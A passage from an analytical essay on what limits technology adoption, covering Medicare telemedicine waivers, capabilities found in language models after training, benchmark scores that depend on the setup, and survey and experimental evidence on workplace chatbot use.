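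| Source | Before | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues, visits | not given | over 40%, early in the pandemic | about 5% |
| *Temporal Trends*, visits | about 1%, 2019 | 17%, April 2020 | 4–6%, from 2022 |
| KFF, patients per quarter | 6.9%, January–March 2020 | 46.7%, April–June 2020 | 12.5%, April–June 2025 |

KFF treats its first figure as the pre-pandemic level and concludes that use has nearly doubled. This understates the growth, because the quarter includes the last weeks of March, when clinics were already switching to video. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of three million adults with public or private insurance and found that telemedicine made up only about 0.25% of their visits in 2019.

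The peak is misleading too, because patients were avoiding doctors' offices and hospitals. *Providing Accountable Care Organizations the Ability to Expand the Use of Telehealth* (2026) is a report to Congress by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. It covers accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for the cost of their patients' care. According to the report, in-person visits fell from 2,405 to 1,375 per 1,000 patients between the first and second quarters of 2020, while telemedicine visits rose from 78 to 773. Telemedicine then made up 36% of all visits, but its share would have been only 24% if in-person visits had not fallen.

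Telemedicine use then fell, although the waivers remained. *Telehealth Utilization During the COVID-19 Pandemic* dates the start of the decline in Medicare to mid-April and May 2020, when in-person visits began to recover. According to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), 48% of patients who received an eligible service used telemedicine at least once in 2020, 34% did in 2021 and 23% did in 2025. The payment rules did not become stricter between 2020 and the autumn of 2025, so they cannot explain the drop from over 40% of visits to about 5%. The emergency caused most of the peak. The looser payment rules can account for at most the remaining five percentage points or so, to which other lasting changes from 2020 also contributed.

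### Patients with other insurance, and patients in other places

Medicare's rule was probably not the only serious obstacle to telemedicine, because hardly anyone with other insurance was using it in 2019. In *Trends in Outpatient Care and Use of Telemedicine After Hospital Discharge*, which covers commercially insured patients, the share of discharges followed by a telemedicine visit within 30 days rose from 0% in April 2019 to 46% a year later. In *Adoption of Telemedicine for Type 1 Diabetes Care During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which followed a group of mostly children's clinics, the share of visits by telemedicine rose from under 1% to 95.2%.

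*National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023* cites private insurance claims in which telemedicine made up 4.9% of visits in December 2023. Telemedicine thus rose from almost nothing to about 5% of visits among both privately insured and Medicare patients, so a simple comparison of the two groups shows no separate effect of Medicare's own rule.

That comparison is unfair to the payment explanation, because private patients faced payment limits too. West Health (2023) reports that only some commercial insurers covered telemedicine before the pandemic, and those that did paid fairly low rates. Medicare's refusal to pay may also have affected patients it didn't cover. A clinic has to buy equipment and reorganise its appointments before it can offer video to anyone, and doing so is less worthwhile if its older patients can't use the service. But this can hardly explain why children's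 clinics did so little by video.

Differences within Medicare are better evidence that the rule mattered. TechTarget's *Telehealth Waiver Boosted Care Access for Medicare Beneficiaries* describes a study in which rural patients, whom the old rule could cover, were more than four times as likely as others to use telemedicine before the waiver. By 2024, according to KFF, 26% of urban patients used it, compared with 19% of rural patients. Better internet connections in cities probably account for part of the change, but the old rule clearly held urban patients back. It is less clear by how much, because rural patients also used very little telemedicine before the waiver, though they had to travel to a clinic for it.

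Some accountable care organisations had permission to treat patients at home by video before the pandemic. Patients of the organisations in the CMS report had 59,944 telemedicine visits in 2019 and 6.5 million in 2020. This suggests that permission alone did little to increase telemedicine use, but not all of these organisations had permission in 2019. Congress extended it to more of them from 1 January 2020, and CMS says it cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of the pandemic, which began within weeks.

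Telemedicine use also varied by region under the same federal waivers. Mafi and colleagues sorted American hospital regions into fifths by how much telemedicine their patients used in 2020. It made up 40.7% of visits in the top fifth and 2.5% in the bottom fifth, although the two groups had used it at almost the same rate in 2019. Sorting regions by telemedicine use guarantees some gap, and more than half of the patients in the bottom fifth lived in rural areas, compared with 5% in the top fifth. Still, Medicare covered telemedicine in both groups, and few doctors and patients in the bottom fifth used it.

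### Forty-three days without the waivers

After the public health emergency ended in May 2023, Congress repeatedly extended the waivers. The last extension expired on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down. This lapse is a cleaner test of the payment rules than their lifting in 2020, because no epidemic changed demand at the same time and doctors and patients already had five years' experience with telemedicine. Mental health care was exempt because Congress had permanently covered remote treatment for patients at home.

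Hospitals began telling Medicare patients that they could not book remote appointments (Kekatos, 2025, *Hospitals, health systems stop Medicare telehealth visits amid government shutdown*). *The shutdown leaves telehealth for Medicare patients in limbo* (Noguchi) describes a telemedicine team that kept working because it also saw patients with private insurance. Both groups had the same staff and equipment but differed in who paid for their care.

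Mehrotra and colleagues measured the early effect of the lapse by comparing records from health systems across the country for the first 17 days of October with those for the preceding three months. Telemedicine's share of visits fell by 24% in traditional Medicare and by 13% in Medicare Advantage, whose plans could keep paying for it. If the 13% fall was unrelated to the lapse, and traditional Medicare would have seen the same fall without it, the lapse reduced telemedicine's share of traditional Medicare visits by about an eighth (1 − 0.76 ÷ 0.87). If clinics responded to the lapse by no longer booking video visits for patients in either program, it caused both falls, and 24% is the better estimate for traditional Medicare.

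A permanent return of the old rule would probably reduce visits by more than either figure. Many doctors expected Congress to pay them later. Johns Hopkins Medicine, for example, went ahead with scheduled visits and held back the bills, according to TechTarget. The total also includes mental health visits, which were exempt. If these made up a third of the total and did not change, a 24% fall overall would mean a 36% fall in the visits that the lapse affected.

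Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty about whether Medicare would pay retroactively. As with the English sawmills, people's beliefs about the law mattered as well as the law itself. Doctors had a financial reason to cancel visits only if they doubted that Medicare would pay later, since they then risked losing the whole fee.

Congress restored the waivers on 12 November and applied them to the period when they had lapsed. Becker's Hospital Review's *8 health systems restore telehealth access after shutdown* reports that several systems resumed remote visits for Medicare patients. The annual figures cannot show the size of the recovery, because a patient who had one video visit in any other month of 2025 still counts as a user.

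The waivers lapsed again for a few days after 30 January 2026. Congress then extended them to 31 December 2027 and again covered the gap retroactively, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. Unless Congress acts before then, most of the old conditions will return in 2028. Mental health patients will still be able to have remote visits at home, but they will need to see the provider in person within the six months before the first one and every year afterwards.

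Congress has hesitated to make the waivers permanent partly because easier visits might lead to more visits and higher spending. Mafi and colleagues found no significant difference in spending between regions with high and low telemedicine use, and think this should ease concerns about large increases. But their estimate is compatible with anything from a 13% fall to a 14% rise in spending, so it doesn't rule out a large increase.

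### Hearing of telemedicine and having to use it

Doctors had heard of telemedicine before 2020. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?* cites a finding that 53% of emergency departments already used it in some form in 2016. In *Exploring Pediatric Tele-Rheumatology Practices During COVID-19*, only four of 18 children's centres had held telemedicine visits before the pandemic, each for under a tenth of its patients. All 18 had switched by the end of March 2020, and that speed suggests that people knew what to do. There is less direct evidence about patients, some of whom may not have known that their own doctor could offer a video visit.

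Most clinics lacked experience with telemedicine, and often the arrangements for offering video at scale. Executives told West Health that they had to build this capacity quickly to keep seeing patients and billing for it. In 2020 doctors had to try telemedicine on nearly everyone at once, including patients who would never have volunteered, whereas Iowa's corn farmers could test hybrid seed on a few acres first. Doctors learned from this forced trial which of their own patients they could treat well on a screen, which they could not have learned from publicity.

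HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026) reports that telemedicine accounted for over 45% of mental health visits in 2021–2023 but 3.3% of other visits. Medicare's waivers covered both in those years, so its payment rule does not explain the gap. Therapists mainly need to talk to patients, while many other doctors need to examine them. Preference also matters. A 2023 study by SteelFisher, McMurtry and colleagues, cited by Mehrotra and colleagues, found that doctors and patients had good experiences with video but preferred in-person care for the future.

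Payment rules still mattered after clinics had experience with telemedicine. Community health centres used telemedicine for 61% of visits in April 2020. A year later, the share was 42% in states that required insurers to pay equally for remote visits and 29% in other states. This 13-point gap is large, although states with such laws may differ in other ways, and the same review found no effect of state policies on whether hospitals had telemedicine.

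The payment rule and the lack of experience reinforced each other, so low use before 2020 can't be divided into fixed portions caused by each. Suppose that video suits 8% of visits, 5% of doctors are ready to offer it, and insurers pay for 10% of the suitable visits. Telemedicine's share of all visits is then 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.04%. If insurers pay for every suitable visit, the share rises to 0.4%. If instead 60% of doctors become ready but payment doesn't change, the share rises to 0.48%. Both changes together raise it to 4.8%, close to the actual level since 2022.

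These inputs are invented, but the pattern fits the evidence. Medicare's rule alone was enough to keep telemedicine use low among its urban patients, but lifting it in 2019 would probably have raised use only slowly, because few clinics were ready and most patients were used to in-person visits. Now that doctors have the equipment and experience, payment is much more likely to be the binding limit for visits that suit video. If the waivers expire at the end of 2027 and nobody expects retroactive payment, telemedicine use outside mental health care should fall by much more than it did in October 2025.

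## Language models: abilities found after the models were built

Companies that build language models often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, much as doctors had to use telemedicine to learn which of their patients it suited. No law hindered the early findings about language models, so they are useful for studying the effect of discovery alone.

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. A computer compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A model that can add will better predict what follows "48 plus 76 is", so training can produce this ability without anyone intending it or writing a rule for addition. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text, but they can't infer from this which tasks it can do. They have to test it on the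 tasks, and the result may depend on how they phrase the request.

### Examples in the prompt

Developers used to get good results on a task by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a large enough model could instead do a task with just a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as comparable earlier models.

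In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with many, although its parameters stayed the same. The task is so artificial that it probably did not appear in GPT-3's training data, which suggests that the model learned it from the examples. But GPT-3 could hardly ever work out a word spelled backwards, no matter how many examples it had.

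An earlier model had shown a weak form of this ability, and the researchers set out to test whether it would grow with model size. It did. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit ones right. Finding the ability therefore took both a much larger model and a new way of prompting it.

### Asking for the steps

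Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, improved the performance of language models without changing them. They gave the models eight sample problems with the reasoning written out, whereas earlier prompts had given only the answers. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the score of Google's largest PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

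They also tested why it worked. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no steps, it did only about as well as with ordinary examples. The same happened when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So the model was apparently using the steps it wrote before answering.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were unnecessary. When they began the answer with "Let's think step by step", an OpenAI model's score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. Its answers to commonsense questions did not improve.

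Some of their other gains are large in large part because the starting score was low. One test asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. Without the added sentence, the model scored 12.8%, although guessing would get about half the answers right. It scored 53.8%, still without the sentence, when the researchers reworded their request for the final answer. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was 79 percentage points with the first wording and 34 with the second. On GSM8K, the gains were 30 and 28 points, so the arithmetic result does not have this weakness.

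Anyone with access to the model could have typed the sentence earlier, but the ability had probably existed for less than two years when Wei and colleagues described it in January 2022. They found that worked examples helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was the first model of its type to reach that size. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without the examples.

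### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and charged nothing for it. The company had made the chatbot by fine-tuning a model that finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

ChatGPT surprised the people who built it. They told Heaven (2023), in interviews for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that developers had been able to connect the same basic models to their own software for almost a year before its release. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, added that ChatGPT and the earlier models had similar scores on standard tests. This looks like the discovery of a use for abilities that already existed.

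OpenAI itself was slow to see that use. In Sequoia's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), its chief executive recalls that the company offered GPT-3 to developers in 2020 because it could not work out what to build with the model and hoped somebody else would. The only real businesses he remembers from then sold automated copywriting. But people loved talking to GPT-3 on OpenAI's test page, though it was terrible at conversation, and this eventually led to ChatGPT.

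However, a developer with the same idea might not have had permission. For a time OpenAI's rules forbade open-ended chatbots, partly because the company feared users would become attached to them. According to NDTV, one man used game designer Jason Rohrer's GPT-3 chatbot to imitate his dead fiancée, and OpenAI cut Rohrer off after he refused to add a monitoring tool. From 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT appeared, developers no longer had to wait for approval (list of changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies*). OpenAI's rules were a supplier's conditions rather than laws, but they could stop a product just as effectively if no other supplier had an equally good model.

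Price and training changed too. ChatGPT was free, and Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told Heaven that adding conversations to the fine-tuning data had made a big difference. The launch is good evidence that low test scores were not what kept the public from using language models in 2022, but it can't show how much of the growth came from the chat window rather than the price, the extra training or OpenAI's looser rules.

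### What later improvements are worth

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, but it is hard to compare ten extra points on a mathematics test with ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into computing power, or "compute". If developers trained a model with compute C, and would have needed C′ to reach the improved score by training alone, the improvement is worth

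C′ / C.

One of their examples concerns a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many attempted solutions to a mathematics problem. OpenAI researchers trained one on human judgements of every step instead of only on whether the final answer was right, and the score rose by 8 percentage points. With the older kind of verifier, a model trained with 200 times as much compute had scored 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the new verifier is worth

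200^(8/20) ≈ 8,

or about eight times the training compute.

Most of the surveyed techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning for them typically cost under 1% of the original training. But running the model could cost more, and a few techniques made each answer at least a hundred times as expensive.

These ratios are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers have reason to choose tests that favor their own technique. The ratio also becomes enormous when extra training hardly raises a score, and one estimate was 1.2 million. They put step-by-step prompting at more than nine on many tests but admit that this is too high, because the largest PaLM model had received too little training for its size. Another family of models gave much lower figures. Davidson and colleagues also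 suspect that combined gains fall well short of the product of the separate gains, so three techniques worth ten each would not be worth a thousand together. It is reasonable to accept that improvements that need little compute are often worth several times the training compute, but not to rely on any single ratio.

The techniques also work in different ways. A prompt brings out an ability the model already has, a calculator supplies one from outside, and fine-tuning changes the model. The survey therefore doesn't measure how much undiscovered ability a finished model has.

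### One model, two scores

The same difficulty affects the newest models. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. Humans can solve all the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official version, although it had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

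OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this to the software that connected the model to the games. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older moves instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

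According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are defensible, because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions and OpenAI's is closer to what its customers use. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

A model's score can depend heavily on the setup used to run it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. When Astra used little reasoning, it scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows a similar gap. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, raised the model's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

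ChatGPT already used both settings, so OpenAI did not discover a new ability in Sol when it adopted them. The official score had understated what customers could get from the model. In other cases, outside software does add new abilities. ARC Prize (2025) credits part of that year's progress on an earlier test to custom systems built around commercial models. In another setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own maze solver and other tools for the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

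### Is discovery the main limit on progress?

If undiscovered abilities were the main limit on AI progress, better ways of using existing models should raise scores more than new models do. The results above allow a rough comparison of the two.

| Change | New model? | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, PaLM | No | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| "Let's think step by step", OpenAI model of 2022 | No | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
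| Two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra | No | ARC-AGI-3, official | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | ARC-AGI-3, official | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Yes | ARC-AGI-3, official | 7.8% | 62.7% |

The largest rise in the table came from a new model. ARC Prize may have changed its standard setup between the tests of Sol and Astra, which would explain some of the rise. But Astra also scored far higher when both models used OpenAI's settings, at least 96.7% compared with Sol's 38.3%. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, where it did better than on the official ones, so the true gap may be wider.

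A new model may also score higher because its developers invented better training methods, as well as because they used more compute. Such inventions are a kind of discovery, and the scores do not separate their effect from that of compute. The evidence therefore counts against a narrower claim, that progress comes mainly from noticing what finished models can already do. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because nobody knows the best score that an old model could reach. The result for Claude Opus 5 suggests that Sol might have done much better with other software. However, the small models that Wei and colleagues tested got worse when they reasoned in steps, so there are limits to how much a good prompt can improve a model's results.

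The two sources of progress also reinforce each other. Researchers first got step-by-step reasoning from models by prompting them for it, and OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer. Once somebody finds a latent ability, developers can target it in further training. How far they can develop it depends partly on their access to computing power.

### Rules that depend on a test

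Some proposed rules would restrict a model based on what it could do when assessed. Such a rule might, for example, cover any model that scores above 50% on a test. If GPT-6 Astra's two scores at low reasoning effort came from that test, the rule would exempt the model at 17.5% and cover the same model at 98.0%.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that assessors use the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that restrictions begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

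It is hard to know how wide the buffer should be. Restrictions that began at a third of the dangerous score would have allowed for the 2.9-fold rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but not for the 4.4-fold rise that step-by-step prompting produced on MultiArith. A wider buffer would catch more such cases, but it would also restrict more models that never become dangerous.

An accurate test of ability can still miss a risk. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI found that it produced only the kinds of unwanted output that the earlier model had, and judged the release acceptable. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity then made many known problems critical. OpenAI may have assessed the model correctly, but it did not anticipate how many people would use it.

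Rules that apply only to large training runs can also miss fine-tuning done later. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 1% of that price would cost $500,000, and at 0.01%, which was enough for some of the techniques, only $5,000. Many more people can afford that, and a system that tracks large chip purchases wouldn't detect it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous uses and restrict access when somebody finds one, but it can't take back parameters it has published.

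## Chatbots at work: an information experiment, firm surveys and a national ban

Even after researchers discover what a model can do, most of its users may never ask it to do those things. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) argues that this gap, the capability overhang, is growing. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it offers governments training programmes and partnerships to close the gap. Chatbots are still a useful case, because researchers in Denmark changed what workers knew about ChatGPT without changing any rule, and a regulator in Italy did the reverse.

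### A sevenfold gap between customers

OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens used by customers on its $20-a-month Plus plan and treated a higher count as a sign of deeper use. Reasoning tokens are the short pieces of text that a model writes while it reasons. A customer at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median customer, and almost three times as many per message, which implies that heavy users also sent more than twice as many messages.

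This ratio compares customers with one another, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's capability they use. It would be well above one even if everybody already used ChatGPT for everything it could help them with, because a programmer has more hard questions for it than a florist. If every customer doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven, even though people would be getting more out of the same model. Also, a long chain of reasoning may not produce a useful answer.

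OpenAI admits that the measure is an imperfect proxy, but thinks it understates the overhang because it leaves out customers on more expensive plans. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus customer, but people who build a product have unusual reasons to use it, so their usage is a poor guide to what other customers are missing. OpenAI's figures on unused features are more informative. Among people who used the paid corporate version every month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search. Some had probably never noticed these features, and others may have been satisfied with a spreadsheet and an ordinary search engine.

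The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that a chatbot hasn't changed people's lives if they use it only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. He suspects that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. On this view, the limit on adoption is weak demand for the current product, and OpenAI has to build something that people want to use every day.

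Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, offer a third explanation, that organisations change slowly. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the factory floor and the work done on it. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products that companies build with it, such as an AI code editor, and from the spread of those products. A method's high test score doesn't show that a product built with it is useful.

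If people underestimate chatbots, accurate information should increase their use. If Evans is right, it will have little effect, because people would learn about abilities they have no use for. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it will have little effect until employers change their rules, software and routines.

### Telling Danish workers how much time they could save

In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard tested the first prediction. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they invited about 100,000 Danes in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, to answer a survey. About 18,000 completed it.

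Almost all the workers had heard of ChatGPT a year after its launch, and 41% had used it for work. The average worker estimated that it could halve the time needed for 32% of their tasks. The estimate was nearly the same among people who had never used ChatGPT (31%) and people who had (33%). Yet workers planned to use it in the next two weeks for only about 23% of the tasks on which they expected it to halve their time. Among those who had never tried it, the share was 3%.

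In the experiment, each worker first judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needed for each of six typical tasks in their occupation, without making the result worse. Roughly 6,000 randomly chosen workers then saw expert ratings of the same tasks, each with a sentence or two of explanation. Another 6,000 or so saw only a summary of their own answers. A language model initially produced the "expert" ratings. Humlum and Vestergaard then rated all 66 tasks independently, agreed with the model on every one, and checked the ratings with specialists in Denmark.

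They estimated the effect with the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁D + β₂T + β₃(T × D).

Y is what a worker believed or did afterwards, and T is 1 for workers who saw the ratings and 0 for the others. D is the worker's first estimate minus the experts', so it is negative for someone who underestimated ChatGPT. If seeing the ratings moves workers towards the experts' estimates, β₃ is negative.

For workers' later estimates of their own time savings, β₃ was −0.149, so the ratings closed about 15% of the gap between workers and experts. But β₂ was −0.021, meaning that seeing the ratings also lowered everyone's estimate by about two percentage points, perhaps because workers thought technology experts were too optimistic. A worker who had started 40 points below the experts therefore changed their estimate by

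−0.021 + (−0.149) × (−0.40) ≈ 0.039,

or about four points upwards. By the same formula, somebody who had started less than 14 points below the experts ended up slightly more pessimistic than before.

Two weeks later, about 4,000 workers from the two groups answered a second survey. More than half of the change in beliefs had lasted, but seeing the ratings had not detectably increased the share of tasks for which workers used ChatGPT, or significantly changed their stated intentions.

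This is weaker evidence than it first appears that lack of information doesn't limit adoption, because the information changed beliefs so little. In the comparison group, workers whose first estimate was 10 points higher later used ChatGPT for only about one percentage point more of their tasks. Even if the belief caused all of that difference, a four-point rise in someone's estimate would raise their use by 0.4 points, from an average of about 8% of tasks. The experiment was too small to detect such an effect. Two weeks is also a short time to change a working habit. Iowa farmers took about five years to try hybrid corn after hearing of it.

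The weak link between belief and use is itself the more important finding. Most workers who expected large savings still did not plan to use ChatGPT, so for them something other than a low opinion of it must have been the obstacle. Humlum and Vestergaard asked these workers for their reasons. Needing training came first, at 42%, and restrictions imposed by the employer came second, at 36%. Fewer than 9% gave fear of losing their job or of becoming dependent on the tool. The answers varied greatly between occupations:

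| Occupation | Time-saving tasks with no plan to use ChatGPT | Reason: need training | Reason: employer restricts use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 35% | 25% | 48% |
| Journalists | 48% | 61% | 15% |
| Teachers | 61% | 66% | 5% |
| Legal professionals | 67% | 38% | 46% |
| Financial advisors | 82% | 33% | 61% |

An employer's rule is a private limit with no legal force outside the firm, but an employee who breaks it can lose their job, which is a more immediate threat than most technology laws pose. Restrictions were most common where workers handle confidential information. Employers may have adopted some of them to comply with data protection or banking law, so some of the limits that workers blamed on their employer may have originated in regulation.

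The need for training is harder to interpret, because anyone who can write a message can use ChatGPT. Workers who had never tried it gave this reason most often, at 51%, so it may partly reflect reluctance. But training could also teach workers what to type, how to check the answer and where the tool fits into the day's work. The experiment told them only that it can halve the time a task takes. Workers could also sign up for a sheet of examples from their own occupation, but those who had seen the ratings were not significantly more interested in one.

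The gap in use between men and women also suggests that non-use is not simply due to a lack of awareness. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, and 12 points less likely than men in the same workplace with similar tasks, yet they expected equally large time savings. Among workers who saw savings but had no plan to use the tool, women were more likely to mention training, while men more often mentioned their employer's restrictions.

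### When the employer encourages it

Employers' attitudes changed quickly. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations in late 2024. By then about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, another 21% allowed it and about 6% prohibited it.

Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where the employer only encouraged use, 76% had used one and 18% used one daily. The share who had ever used one was 69% where the employer only provided training and 57% where it only bought a company chatbot. Where the employer did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily.

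These policies were not randomly assigned, so they did not necessarily cause the differences. A manager may encourage chatbot use after noticing that half the staff already use them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that a firm's age, size, productivity and other recorded traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, and that the pattern remained when they compared workers with similar tasks. These results make some alternative explanations less likely, but they don't rule out that managers who are enthusiastic about chatbots hire people who already share that enthusiasm.

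They also linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, its users' pay and hours had not changed measurably compared with those of similar non-users, and the estimates exclude average effects larger than 2%. Evans could take this as a sign that chatbots were not yet very useful. Narayanan and Kapoor could equally point out that work was still being rearranged, since a quarter of the new AI-related tasks workers described consisted of fitting the tools into the workplace. Both interpretations concern the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

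### What American firms say

The main evidence on American firms comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, for which the US Census Bureau contacts about 1.2 million businesses. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added detailed questions about AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that about 18% of firms were using AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share has risen only slowly since. It was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and just over 21% in the second quarter, according to a federal estimate cited by TechInformed.

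Only about 10% of the businesses responded to the special questions. That produced about 117,000 answers, so chance errors are small, but a large sample doesn't remove the bias if firms that use AI are more or less willing to respond than other firms. A reported 18% would correspond to a true share of about 10% if AI users were twice as likely as other firms to answer, and about 31% if they were half as likely. The Bureau can correct for differences in size and industry between firms that answer and those that don't, but not for differences in interest between otherwise similar firms.

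Other surveys give far higher numbers. John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the Census questions, explains the difference in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). An Atlanta Fed survey of about 1,000 firms found that close to 80% used AI, but it gave more weight to firms with more employees. The headline Census figure counts every firm equally, and the median American firm has fewer than five employees. When Bonney and colleagues weight the answers by employment, their estimate rises from 18% to 32%, and reaches 60–70% for very large firms in information, finance and professional services. Comparisons over time also need care, because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, having previously asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

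According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 56% of American firms had no plan to use AI in the next six months, and 22% did not know. The Department also published the reasons firms in its own state gave. North Carolina is a reasonable stand-in for the country, since it was within about one percentage point of the national figure on all six measures the Department compared.

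In *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*, Smith (2026) reports that 63% of firms with no plans to use AI said it was not applicable to their business. Firms could choose several reasons. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge, and the same share cited privacy or security. The technology was not mature enough for 13%, 7% found it too expensive and 6% lacked skilled staff. The firms that said AI was not applicable make up about 36% of all firms in the state, and those that cited a lack of knowledge make up about 12%.

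A firm that answers "not applicable" may have no use for AI, in which case the limit is demand, or its owner may have failed to see a use, in which case the limit is awareness. Differences between industries support the first interpretation. Nationally, 38% of information businesses used AI, compared with 9% in construction and 5% in agriculture. Chatbots can't do physical work such as laying bricks, so a builder who answers "not applicable" may have considered AI properly.

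However, builders also write quotes, chase late payments and answer complaints. Among North Carolina firms whose employees used generative AI, 88% reported using it for writing or editing, which nearly every business has to do. The seaweed farmers of Nusa Penida, who had not looked at pod size in 18 years, would probably have called it "not applicable" too. The person filling in the survey may also not know what the staff are doing. Nationally, 23% of firms reported that employees used AI for work tasks, slightly more than reported using it in a business function.

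A survey can't distinguish firms that have no use for a chatbot from firms whose owners have overlooked a use, because owners can't report a use they haven't noticed. Researchers could test this by setting up a chatbot for a random sample of the firms that answered "not applicable", showing the owners how to use it for a month and counting how many then paid to keep it. If hardly any did, the owners were right that they had no use for it.

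General ignorance of AI is unlikely to be the explanation. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compares a survey of its staff with one of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, although 91% of the staff who responded and 39% of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. However, someone can know that AI writes good software without knowing what it could do for a roofing company.

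### Legal uncertainty in Europe

The North Carolina figures do not show how many firms held back because of the law, but Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks about this directly. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (Eurostat, 2026) reports that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8% two years earlier. Firms that had considered AI but did not use it gave very different reasons from firms in North Carolina, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI). A dash in the table means there is no comparable figure.

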